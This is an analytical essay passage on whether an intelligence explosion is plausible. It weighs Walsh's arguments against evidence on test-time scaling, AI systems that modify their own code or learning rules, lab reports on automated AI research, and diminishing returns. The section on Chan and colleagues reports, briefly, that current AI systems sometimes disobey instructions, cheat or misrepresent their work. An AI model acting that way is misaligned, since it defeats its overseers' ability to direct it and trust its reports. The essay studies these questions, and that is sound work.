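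Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, on 496 long tasks in searching, coding, reasoning and tool use. To measure the effect of extra time, the researchers told any agent that tried to finish to continue until it had used up a fixed budget. Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and a few got worse from the start. Agents failed on some tasks with a large budget that they had solved with a small one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the growing record of earlier steps, which interferes with the agent's reasoning, and to chance, because each run started afresh. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may improve for longer before levelling off.

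If a model solves a problem with probability s on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that gets the right answer on only 1 per cent of its tries has a 95 per cent chance of getting it at least once in 300 tries. But more tries don't help if the success rate is zero. Walsh assumes that the dog's chance at chess is zero, while the researcher in the speed explosion has some chance of success on each problem.

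The formula applies to a single problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that applying it to a set of problems, using the model's average success rate, overestimates how many the model will solve. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all its tries. If it has an even chance on every problem, ten tries will solve nearly all of them. But if it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, extra tries will not raise the share solved above half. In general, as the number of tries grows, the share of problems with at least one correct try rises towards the share that the model can ever solve.

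Progress toward the ceiling can also be slow. For one common distribution of success rates across problems, Bay and Yearick derive a failure rate that eventually falls as n to the power −α, where n is the number of tries and α is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. If α is one half, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tries.

Somebody also has to recognize the right answer. A common method is to choose the answer that appears most often across the tries, but with enough tries this will be the model's most common answer, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten tries will include the right answer 97 per cent of the time, but as the number of tries grows, this method becomes almost certain to choose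 the wrong one. Bay and Yearick find that the choice settles within a few dozen tries, after which more tries use more computation and can lower accuracy. Li and colleagues found that their agents often produced a correct solution but failed to pick it out.

A reliable check closes the gap. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can pick one valid proof out of a million attempts. Tests can do something similar for computer code, but less reliably, because wrong code sometimes passes. Hariri and colleagues point out that an incomplete check lets through more wrong answers as the number of attempts grows. So whether a faster system gets better results depends partly on how easy it is to check answers in its field.

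These results favour Walsh in one respect. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) says, almost in his own terms, that "longer reasoning is not itself the source of improvement". But the results are weak evidence about a fast human-level researcher. The model in these experiments stays the same however long it reasons, and unless someone saves its work, it may have to repeat it for the next question. A person who thinks about a problem for a year, by contrast, remembers the dead ends and learns from them.

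### Computation that changes the dog

Walsh left out Vinge's aside that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". Training does something like this rewiring to a neural network, by adjusting the strengths of its connections until it performs better. A small speech-recognition network run a thousand times as fast will make the same mistakes sooner, but a larger network trained on more recordings with the extra computing power may avoid them.

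Moore's law has helped AI both by running existing systems faster and by letting researchers train larger ones. Walsh acknowledges the second benefit later in his 2016 paper, where he attributes recent advances in speech recognition and computer vision largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks, both of which needed more processing power. By his account, then, faster hardware let researchers build systems that could do what earlier ones could not. The dog argument works against the claim that running a fixed system faster makes it more intelligent, but much of AI's benefit from faster hardware came through training.

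Training also affects how much a system gains from time to think. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in 2025, used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to reason at length. *When More Thinking Hurts* compares two models of similar size, R1-32B and s1-32B, and finds that R1-32B keeps benefiting from extra reasoning for longer. Developers therefore have to weigh computation used for training against computation used for answering. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats the two as a single budget and finds that developers who plan to sample many answers should train a model for longer than they otherwise would.

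Speed can also produce better training data. Sotala's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned from records of human games and then from games against itself, far more than any person could play in a lifetime. Its developers used the results to improve its judgement of positions, so fast play made it better in later games. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, because the rules are fixed and determine who won. A program that simulates a conversation has only its own model of how people behave, and needs outside data to find out where that model is wrong. Sotala thinks videos, forums and e-mail lists could supply a lot of it.

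## Is human-level intelligence a tipping point?

Many descriptions of the singularity assume that machine intelligence will take off once it reaches the human level. Walsh quotes a 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom wrote that human-level AI "leads quickly" to AI above the human level, and that machines and people will probably be evenly matched only briefly. In his second argument, which he calls "anthropocentric", Walsh asks why growth should take off at our level rather than another.

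### Walsh's objections

Walsh first questions the phrase "human-level". He places human intelligence on a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human, but says it is better thought of as a probability distribution than as a point, because people differ. It is unclear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the smartest who ever lived. In the extract from *2062*, he adds the smartest person in the room and the smartest who might ever live as possible thresholds.

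Walsh also draws on the history of science. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around us, and Darwin that we differ little from apes. Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special either. These examples are a good warning against vanity but weak evidence about where a threshold lies. Darwin's example even weakens his argument somewhat. If we differ so little from apes, then a small difference in brains was enough to produce science and computers, and a small step beyond us might also have large effects. Walsh concedes that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, but sees no reason to expect it to be ours.

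Finally, Walsh accuses his opponents of circular reasoning. Some of them, whom he does not name, say that the human level is special because only humans can design new intelligence, which will not have to wait for reproduction and evolution. Walsh replies that this assumes what they are trying to prove, that we are clever enough to design a machine that can start the singularity. He writes that we may be unable to build superhuman AI, and that even if we do build it, it may not be able to start a singularity.

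Walsh can't fault others for assuming that we can build superhuman AI, because he expects it too. He is right that our ability to build an AI system doesn't show that the system could build a better one, but Good and Chalmers argued that it could rather than simply assuming it.

### Could the tipping point lie below us?

Walsh goes further in *2062*, arguing in the Scroll.in extract that the tipping point is unlikely to be below human intelligence. If it were, we could probably simulate such a machine today, use the simulation to build a smarter one, and so start the process ourselves. The tipping point must therefore be at our level or above. If it is far above, we might not be smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

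The first part of this assumes that we can simulate anything less intelligent than ourselves, which is false. In about 2017, shortly before *2062* came out, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Hundreds of people had studied them for thirty years, but OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm from the bottom up, was by its own account less than halfway to its goal.

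Walsh could drop the simulation and argue that if a level below human intelligence were enough, people would already have started an explosion. But people can't copy themselves or edit their own brains. A program with less research ability than a good scientist might still start the process if its developers could run a million copies and rewrite it every week. Yampolskiy also wrote in 2015 that he could not rule out a self-improving system below the human level. And people may have already started the process. They have had much the same brains for many thousands of years but computers for less than a century, so the lack of an explosion so far may just mean that the early stages are slow.

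The second part of Walsh's step is more plausible, but people could reach a distant tipping point gradually, by building somewhat better machines and using them as tools to build the next ones. The distance would then delay a singularity without ruling it out.

### A threshold set by the designers

One reason to care about the human level is that humans design the machines, and this holds whether or not we have a special place in the universe. If a system can do the research that produced it, its makers are no longer the only ones who can improve it. If a species half as intelligent as ours had invented computers, the relevant threshold would have been that species' level.

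This also answers Walsh's question about which human a machine has to pass. The relevant humans are competent AI researchers, because the average person couldn't improve a learning algorithm, and a machine wouldn't need to be as smart as the smartest person who ever lived to do so. A system that can do all the intellectual work people do matches these researchers by definition, as Yampolskiy points out for superintelligence. But a system only as intelligent as the average human, which is how Chalmers defines AI, might not.

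Matching the researchers may still not be enough, because the next improvement could be harder than those before it. Yampolskiy raised another doubt in 2015, pointing out that people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. The comparison is loose, because AI researchers don't fully understand the networks they train either, yet they still make better ones by changing the training method, the data or the size. A machine could improve its successor in the same way without understanding itself.

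Everitt and colleagues answer Walsh with an idea from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark distinguishes three stages of life by how much of itself an organism can design. Evolution shapes both the hardware and software of bacteria. Humans can redesign their software, for example by going to school, but evolution still determines their hardware. An artificial general intelligence could redesign both, which Everitt and colleagues say "may give unprecedented opportunities for quick development".

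Tegmark's stages explain why a given level of ability could lead to faster progress in a machine than in a person, but not why the tipping point should be at the human level. A program far less capable than a person also runs on hardware and software that can change, so if anything, the stages are a reason to think the tipping point could be lower.

### The Church–Turing thesis

Yampolskiy gives a different reason in his 2017 reply, writing that some experts consider the human level special because of the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis is that a *Turing machine*, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules, can carry out every "effective" method of calculation. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine given its description, much as a computer can run any program. Yampolskiy takes the thesis to make human-level intelligence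 equivalent to a universal Turing machine, provided that the human has unlimited time and paper.

But "effective" has a technical meaning here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and gives its result in a finite number of steps. A person could follow it with only pencil and paper, and it demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". When Turing wrote in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote. The thesis therefore compares a machine with a clerk who follows instructions, and does not cover a scientist who invents them.

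Ordinary programmable computers are universal machines too, apart from their limited memory. Engineers have built them since the 1940s, and none has begun to improve itself explosively, so universality can't be the tipping point.

Universality doesn't determine a machine's speed either. Copeland (2002) notes that Turing and the logician Emil Post listed the basic operations of such machines without saying how long each one takes. Two machines can both be universal even if one finishes a calculation in a second and the other takes a billion years.

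Universality also doesn't involve any skill at redesign. If a program for superintelligence exists, a clerk with enough time and paper could carry it out by hand, but might not have been able to write it. Self-improvement depends on finding the better program. If human thinking is a form of computation, universality implies that a computer could in principle think as we do, but Walsh already accepts that machines can match us.

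### One researcher and a whole field

Much of Walsh's point still holds in a different form. AI advances through the work of thousands of people, so a machine that matches one of them adds very little. Bostrom himself, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, distinguishes the point when a machine matches the human baseline from the later point when it matches "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity".

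If a field has 10,000 researchers, one machine of equal ability increases the workforce by 0.01%. Bostrom's crossover comes only when the machines together contribute more to the research than all the people do.

How long that takes depends largely on what it costs to run a copy. If the developer can afford only one at first, and the cost halves every year, reaching 10,000 copies on the same budget will take more than thirteen years. But training a large model usually takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who could train a human-level researcher could probably run many copies at once. The developer might then go from one researcher to the equivalent of a whole field within months. The copies would have the same blind spots, however, and might be worth less than an equal number of different people.

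A tipping point of this kind depends on the number, speed and cost of the machines as well as the intelligence of each one, so it is not a level of intelligence.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Bostrom's claim that machines will match us only briefly also depends on how wide the range of human intelligence is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has argued that it is narrow, with Einstein and the "village idiot" close together on a scale that includes animals. Human brains are almost identical in design, so on this view a little engineering would take a machine from one end of the range to the other. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sums up the expected result as AI that "will be superhuman before you notice it's nearly human", but rejects the reasoning behind it.

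AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* develops the objection that similar designs can perform very differently. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. If harmful mutations explain some of the differences between people, we can infer little from small differences in design about how hard it is to build a better mind. There is also evidence that the human range is wide. In a 1957 study by William Shockley, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. But we would expect people to vary considerably anyway, so AI Impacts concludes that human variation is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress.

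The time AI took to cross the human performance range in particular tasks is more direct evidence. The table combines figures from several AI Impacts pages, including *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). The image classification figure comes from an AI Impacts summary (2020).

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
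|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World-class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Image classification | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best human players. The first complete chess program had a rating of around 800, though the source for this is unreliable. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the best human rating was 2851, and by 2020 the best program had reached 3558. Ratings therefore rose by about 43 points a year up to the human level and 47 a year beyond it.

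This only partly supports Walsh. People improved the chess programs, and a program that plays chess well can't help them write a better one, so there was no reason to expect a sudden acceleration. AI Impacts also warns that past crossing times are less informative if future progress comes from recursive self-improvement. The crossing times do count against Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow for any method of improvement. Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, found the data hard to reconcile with the "common-sense force" of Yudkowsky's argument. But three of the four cases in the table are board games, and in the fourth, AI crossed the human range in three years.

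### No single crossing

Each of these tasks has its own measure of performance, but general intelligence doesn't. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any overall score depends on how much weight each ability gets, and that equally plausible weights could give a very different result. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others, without ever going through a phase in which its abilities are broadly like ours. This supports Walsh's doubts about "human-level", but it also undermines his spectrum from cockroach to human. They point out that without a single scale, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

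The systems of 2026 fit this description. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that some of the most advanced systems match or exceed human baselines on particular types of task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares language models on eight groups of abilities. General knowledge, language and social cognition are among the strongest, while planning, reasoning about means and ends, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight are among the weakest. The best-scoring models, from Google's Gemini 3 family, are no longer the newest. But the stronger and weaker models did well and badly in much the same areas, which suggests that general improvement doesn't quickly even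 out the weaknesses.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model working on chess endgames that did not change its approach after repeated failures, even though it could have used its "superhuman coding abilities" and a chess library it had already loaded to check whether the positions it proposed were valid. The paper attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, but acknowledges that newer models may not make the same mistake.

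Only some of these weaknesses matter for an intelligence explosion. A system doesn't need to load a dishwasher to improve a learning algorithm, but it does need to plan and to notice when an approach isn't working. As long as it lacks an ability that research requires, people have to supply it, and how fast they work limits the whole project.

Suppose machines can do a fraction f of the research in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. By Amdahl's law, the research goes 1/(1−f) times as fast, which is the same hyperbola as in Walsh's first quibble. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does going from 98 to 99 per cent. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, when machines took over people's last tasks, and by then they might have been superhuman at the others for years. Bostrom could be right that machines and people would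 be evenly matched only briefly, or there might be no such period. But some experiments can't be sped up, so f would stay below 1 even if machines did all the thinking.

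## Can a system that is good at tasks improve its own ability to learn?

An intelligence explosion requires machines that can do AI research, and Walsh doubts that skill at other tasks will give them that ability. In his third argument, "meta-intelligence", he accuses proponents of the singularity of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. A program may use machine learning to get better at understanding texts or proving mathematical identities, but Walsh sees no reason to expect it to improve the algorithm it learns with. He counts this among his strongest arguments, and Yampolskiy thinks it is probably the strongest of the six.

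### Deep learning, Mandarin and IQ

When Walsh wrote in 2016, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had recently transformed speech recognition and computer vision. But a network that recognized speech better did not help design the next network. Human researchers had made every improvement to the learning algorithms, and Walsh thought their progress had not been especially fast or easy. He added that learning algorithms often reach a plateau on a task, after which no amount of adjustment seems to help.

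Walsh gave a more specific example in *2062* (included in the Scroll.in extract). Deep Speech 2, built by the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. It still takes as long to learn Mandarin as it always did, because its skill has not improved the deep-learning algorithm.

Walsh's example of Deep Speech 2 is accurate but narrow. The system turns sound into text, so it could never have proposed a change to a learning algorithm, however good it became. The example shows that a system can be superhuman at one task and useless at AI research. Good and Chalmers could accept that, since their arguments start from a machine that matches or surpasses people across intellectual tasks in general.

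Walsh also writes that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Test designers rescale IQ tests to keep the average at 100. Without the rescaling, average scores would have risen over the past century, but only slowly. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect. Walsh thinks improving your IQ is still about as slow and painful as it was a century ago. In *2062*, he says the same about learning a second language, and notes that the usual explanations for the Flynn effect are better nutrition, healthcare and access to school.

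Those explanations make the Flynn effect a poor test of his argument. If children score higher because they eat better, their intelligence did not cause the improvement. Over the same century, people became much better at research because they had computers, better instruments and more knowledge to build on. Slow growth in IQ therefore doesn't imply slow growth in people's ability to make discoveries.

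Walsh cut the sentence about people using only a fraction of their brains from the *AI Magazine* version, but he kept the question that followed from it, whether electronic brains might "never get beyond a fraction of their fundamental capabilities". Without that sentence, the question has little support. In *2062* he even writes that people, unlike Deep Speech 2, become better learners as they learn new tasks. Both remarks about people could be true, since a child who learns to read will find history easier without getting any quicker at memorizing dates.

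### Is AI research just another task?

Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence, which by definition surpasses people at AI research, could improve its successor up to whatever limits physics or theory impose. The argument is valid, but it assumes a machine that already surpasses the best AI researchers, and Walsh asks whether skill at other tasks would ever produce one. Similarly, someone who is better than everyone at everything could beat the world chess champion, but that doesn't show whether good mathematicians become good at chess. Yampolskiy concedes that the possibility of improving intelligence "remains a speculation", which is why he ranks the objection so highly.

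Walsh expects superhuman AI, which makes his position harder to defend. If machines outperform the best people across most intellectual work by the 2050s, it would be odd for AI research to be one of the few exceptions, since it consists largely of reading, reasoning, programming and interpreting experiments that run on computers. Walsh could answer that AI research will be among the last skills machines acquire, or that even superhuman researchers will find further improvements too hard. The second answer relies on his separate argument about diminishing returns.

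A better reply than Yampolskiy's comes from Walsh's own description of how deep learning advanced. He says that people improved the algorithms by "applying our own intelligence to their design". They proposed changes, wrote code, ran experiments and kept what worked, without any special faculty for improving intelligence. If that is all it takes, improving a learning algorithm is a task like any other, and a machine might learn to do it. Walsh's argument then depends on how far skill at programming or mathematics carries over to AI research.

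Ten years after Walsh's paper, there is evidence on this question, but it concerns several different achievements. An AI system might speed up or adjust parts of its own training, find a better rule for learning, or do all the work of producing its successor without people. Only the last would meet the requirement of Good's intelligence explosion, which depends on machines designing better machines.

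### Tuning parts of the training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by a process like natural selection. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, a language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator scores each new version. The best versions are used in the next round. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels among the applications. A kernel is a short, heavily used program, and training a neural network is largely matrix multiplication. A faster kernel can therefore shorten the training of the next language model, which AlphaEvolve might then use.

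This is a real feedback loop, but a faster kernel does not change what a network learns from an example. Developers can train the same network faster, or a larger one for the same money. The larger network may well be more capable, as the history of deep learning suggests, but the learning algorithm Walsh was writing about stays the same.

People also decide what AlphaEvolve should aim for. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing with encrypted data on Google's chips, a human programmer first supplies expert instructions, some starting code and the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and finding scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. If they had chosen a bad scoring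 rule, AlphaEvolve would have produced programs that scored well on it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other systems that automate parts of AI development in this way.

| System | What the agents change | How each change is judged |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small language model | Training loss or efficiency |
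| NanoGPT Speedrun | Training configurations for a small language model | Training speed and model quality |
| Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher | The way a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one | Performance of the stronger model |
| AIDE2 | Tools and instructions for an automated experiment loop | Scores on separate benchmarks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' own code | Scores on programming benchmarks |

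The NanoGPT system's agents reportedly beat the human baseline, and the Weak-to-Strong Researcher reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the self-improving system that Walsh said nobody had built. It maintains an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and uses programming tests to decide which ones to keep. Modifying an agent is a programming job, so an agent that programs better may also be better at making the next change. That would be recursive self-improvement on a small scale. But some parts of the search process are fixed, so the agents cannot improve them.

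All five systems rely on a score that a computer can calculate. The score makes it easy to tell whether a change helped, but limits the systems to problems for which someone has already decided what counts as better.

### Finding a new learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an *update rule* determines how an agent changes in response to its experience and rewards. Researchers have traditionally worked out these rules by hand and written them as equations. Walsh saw no reason to think a system could improve this kind of fundamental algorithm.

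Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, published a method in *Nature* for learning the rule itself. They replaced the equations with a second neural network, the *meta-network*, which uses an agent's predictions and rewards to work out how the agent should change. The process of discovery had four steps:

1. The researchers gave the meta-network random settings, so that at first it was a random update rule.
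2. They created a large population of agents, each in its own environment, which all learned by this rule.
3. They estimated how well the agents performed, and calculated how to adjust the meta-network so that agents using it would perform better.
4. They repeated this until the rule had become a fast and effective way to learn.

The researchers also had the agents make some predictions without specifying what to predict. The agents ended up predicting useful things, such as when a large reward was coming.

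The researchers discovered the first version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. According to davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, it outperformed earlier rules designed by people, with an average score of 13.86 after excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Random play scores 0 on this benchmark and a human player scores 1. The rule also worked in two collections of game environments it had not been trained on. Adding those collections to the training produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Agents much larger than those used in the discovery could also learn by the new rules, and the results improved as the researchers added more, and more varied, environments.

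Earlier results were more modest. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019) reported a learned rule that outperformed human-designed algorithms in some cases. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described a rule found using only toy problems, and agents that learned by it achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. It took five more years to find a rule that beat the best human designs on those games.

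These results answer part of Walsh's argument. He complained that Deep Speech 2's skill had not fed back into its algorithm, but here the experience of many agents produced a learning rule that helped new agents learn better. Disco103 did not improve the procedure that discovered it, however, so Walsh's distinction still applies to that procedure. People designed it, chose the environments and wrote the software that ran hundreds of agents in parallel. An agent trained with Disco103 may be good at the dungeon game NetHack, but that skill does not help it design a better way to search for learning rules.

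A language model might be more useful for that, since it can write code. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. One of the algorithms it found, VAD-CFR, is a new variant of a method that repeatedly adjusts a strategy to reduce regret about past choices, and it outperformed the best existing ones. A general-purpose model had therefore helped invent a learning algorithm, but that algorithm trains game players and does not improve the language model that proposed it.

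### What the laboratories report about themselves

The companies that build the most capable language models now use them throughout their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the companies' figures on this use. The figures are self-reported, and the companies keep much of the data needed to check them private. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic has acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the supervision figures.

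The share of code a system writes does not measure how much it speeds up research. If staff used to spend a quarter of their time writing code, handing over four fifths of that work would free a fifth of their time and let them get through about 1.25 times as much work. The gain could be larger if easier coding makes new kinds of experiment worthwhile, or smaller if people have to use the saved time for checking. The second figure is more relevant to Walsh's argument because it covers whole pieces of research work, not just coding. But people still supervise that work, and the figure does not measure how much the work contributes to the next model.

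OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in July OpenAI had also advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They point out that the 81-page document describing the model's capabilities and risks does not mention this.

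Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, but says "We are not there yet". This is a stricter standard than a system improving its own ability to improve, which could happen with people still involved.

### Research without a score

Systems that improve a fixed score do only part of a researcher's job. Researchers also choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and recognize when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tested these abilities in AI agents by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to grade the results. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control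 them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a further budget for experiments, and access to the web, where the original findings were not yet available. They handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

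The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' first ideas had been reasonable, and similar to the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it stopped looking for others and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

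Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably judge research, developers could train agents on their verdicts and make rapid progress. But they can't tell whether these reviewers are that reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

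The study also included a small, direct test of meta-intelligence. After some pilot runs, the team asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' *scaffold*, the software and instructions that surround a model and let it work on long tasks. Claude gave far too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the main problems. So a model that was very good at programming was poor at improving another AI system, at least in this one attempt, as Walsh would have predicted. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which leading models played a complicated board game no better after 30 games, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

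The rejections are clear, but the study is small. To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold. It found a better data set than Opus did, but spent its whole budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for the view that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. The team could not test Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this field. Stronger models have come out since.

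Other AI-written papers have done better in peer review. Chan and colleagues mention one that passed at a workshop of a major conference, where standards can be lower than in the main programme. Kirgis and colleagues add that its makers had submitted three. Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

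### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

Chan and colleagues give the most direct answer, in a paper from September 2026. It has 22 authors, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on explosions driven by software alone, because developers can use a better program immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

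They say an intelligence explosion has not begun, because productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" for one, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. The threshold comes from an economic analysis of when AI systems can keep accelerating AI progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. Crossing it is necessary for an explosion driven by software but might not be enough, since the acceleration could be slow or brief. Three of the 22 authors list OpenAI or Anthropic among their affiliations, and much of the evidence comes from those companies. The paper calls on governments to require better data and admits that it is hard to say exactly what would count as the onset.

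Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could become. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a researcher's daily work takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that systems as good as the best human researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems do.

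It also assumes that they will be that good, which Walsh disputes. Twenty million copies of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run a huge number of experiments, but they might all abandon the promising ideas too early. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They also report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

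Even good automated researchers would have to wait for new models to train, which can take three months or more for a leading model. This limits how often a new generation can take over the work. Developers might get round the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far that could go or which research tasks will remain hard to automate. Whether the gains would then compound depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

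In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations of the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can do, in which systems complete research projects that take people months by the middle of 2028. However, the agents in the NeurIPS experiment settled on bad approaches with days to spare, so the length of the task was not why they failed.

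The more AI progress depends on open-ended research, the more that weakness matters, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much it does. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, agents without much judgement could still speed it up a great deal. Walsh's view that deep learning advanced mainly through larger data sets and networks gives this possibility some support. But larger networks need more processors, which a program can't get by rewriting its own code.

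## Do the gains from self-improvement shrink too fast?

Even if machines learn to do AI research as well as people, they can keep improving only if there are improvements left to find. Walsh's fourth argument, "diminishing returns", is that each improvement may be smaller than the last, or harder to make. Chalmers had already called this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and economists have since tried to measure it.

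### Low-hanging fruit and the complexity brake

Walsh observes that proponents of the singularity usually expect each generation of machines to improve on the last by about the same fraction. With most AI systems so far, however, researchers have found plenty of "low hanging fruit" at the start and then struggled to get much further, which he thinks helps explain why early AI researchers were so optimistic. A system might improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass a certain level.

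In a second version of the argument, the problems get harder. Walsh takes this idea from a 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Greaves, who called it the "complexity brake". They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need, and that this slows progress towards understanding cognition. Walsh adds that some people think theoretical physics faces the same problem. Even exponential improvement in AI might not be enough if the next step gets harder even faster.

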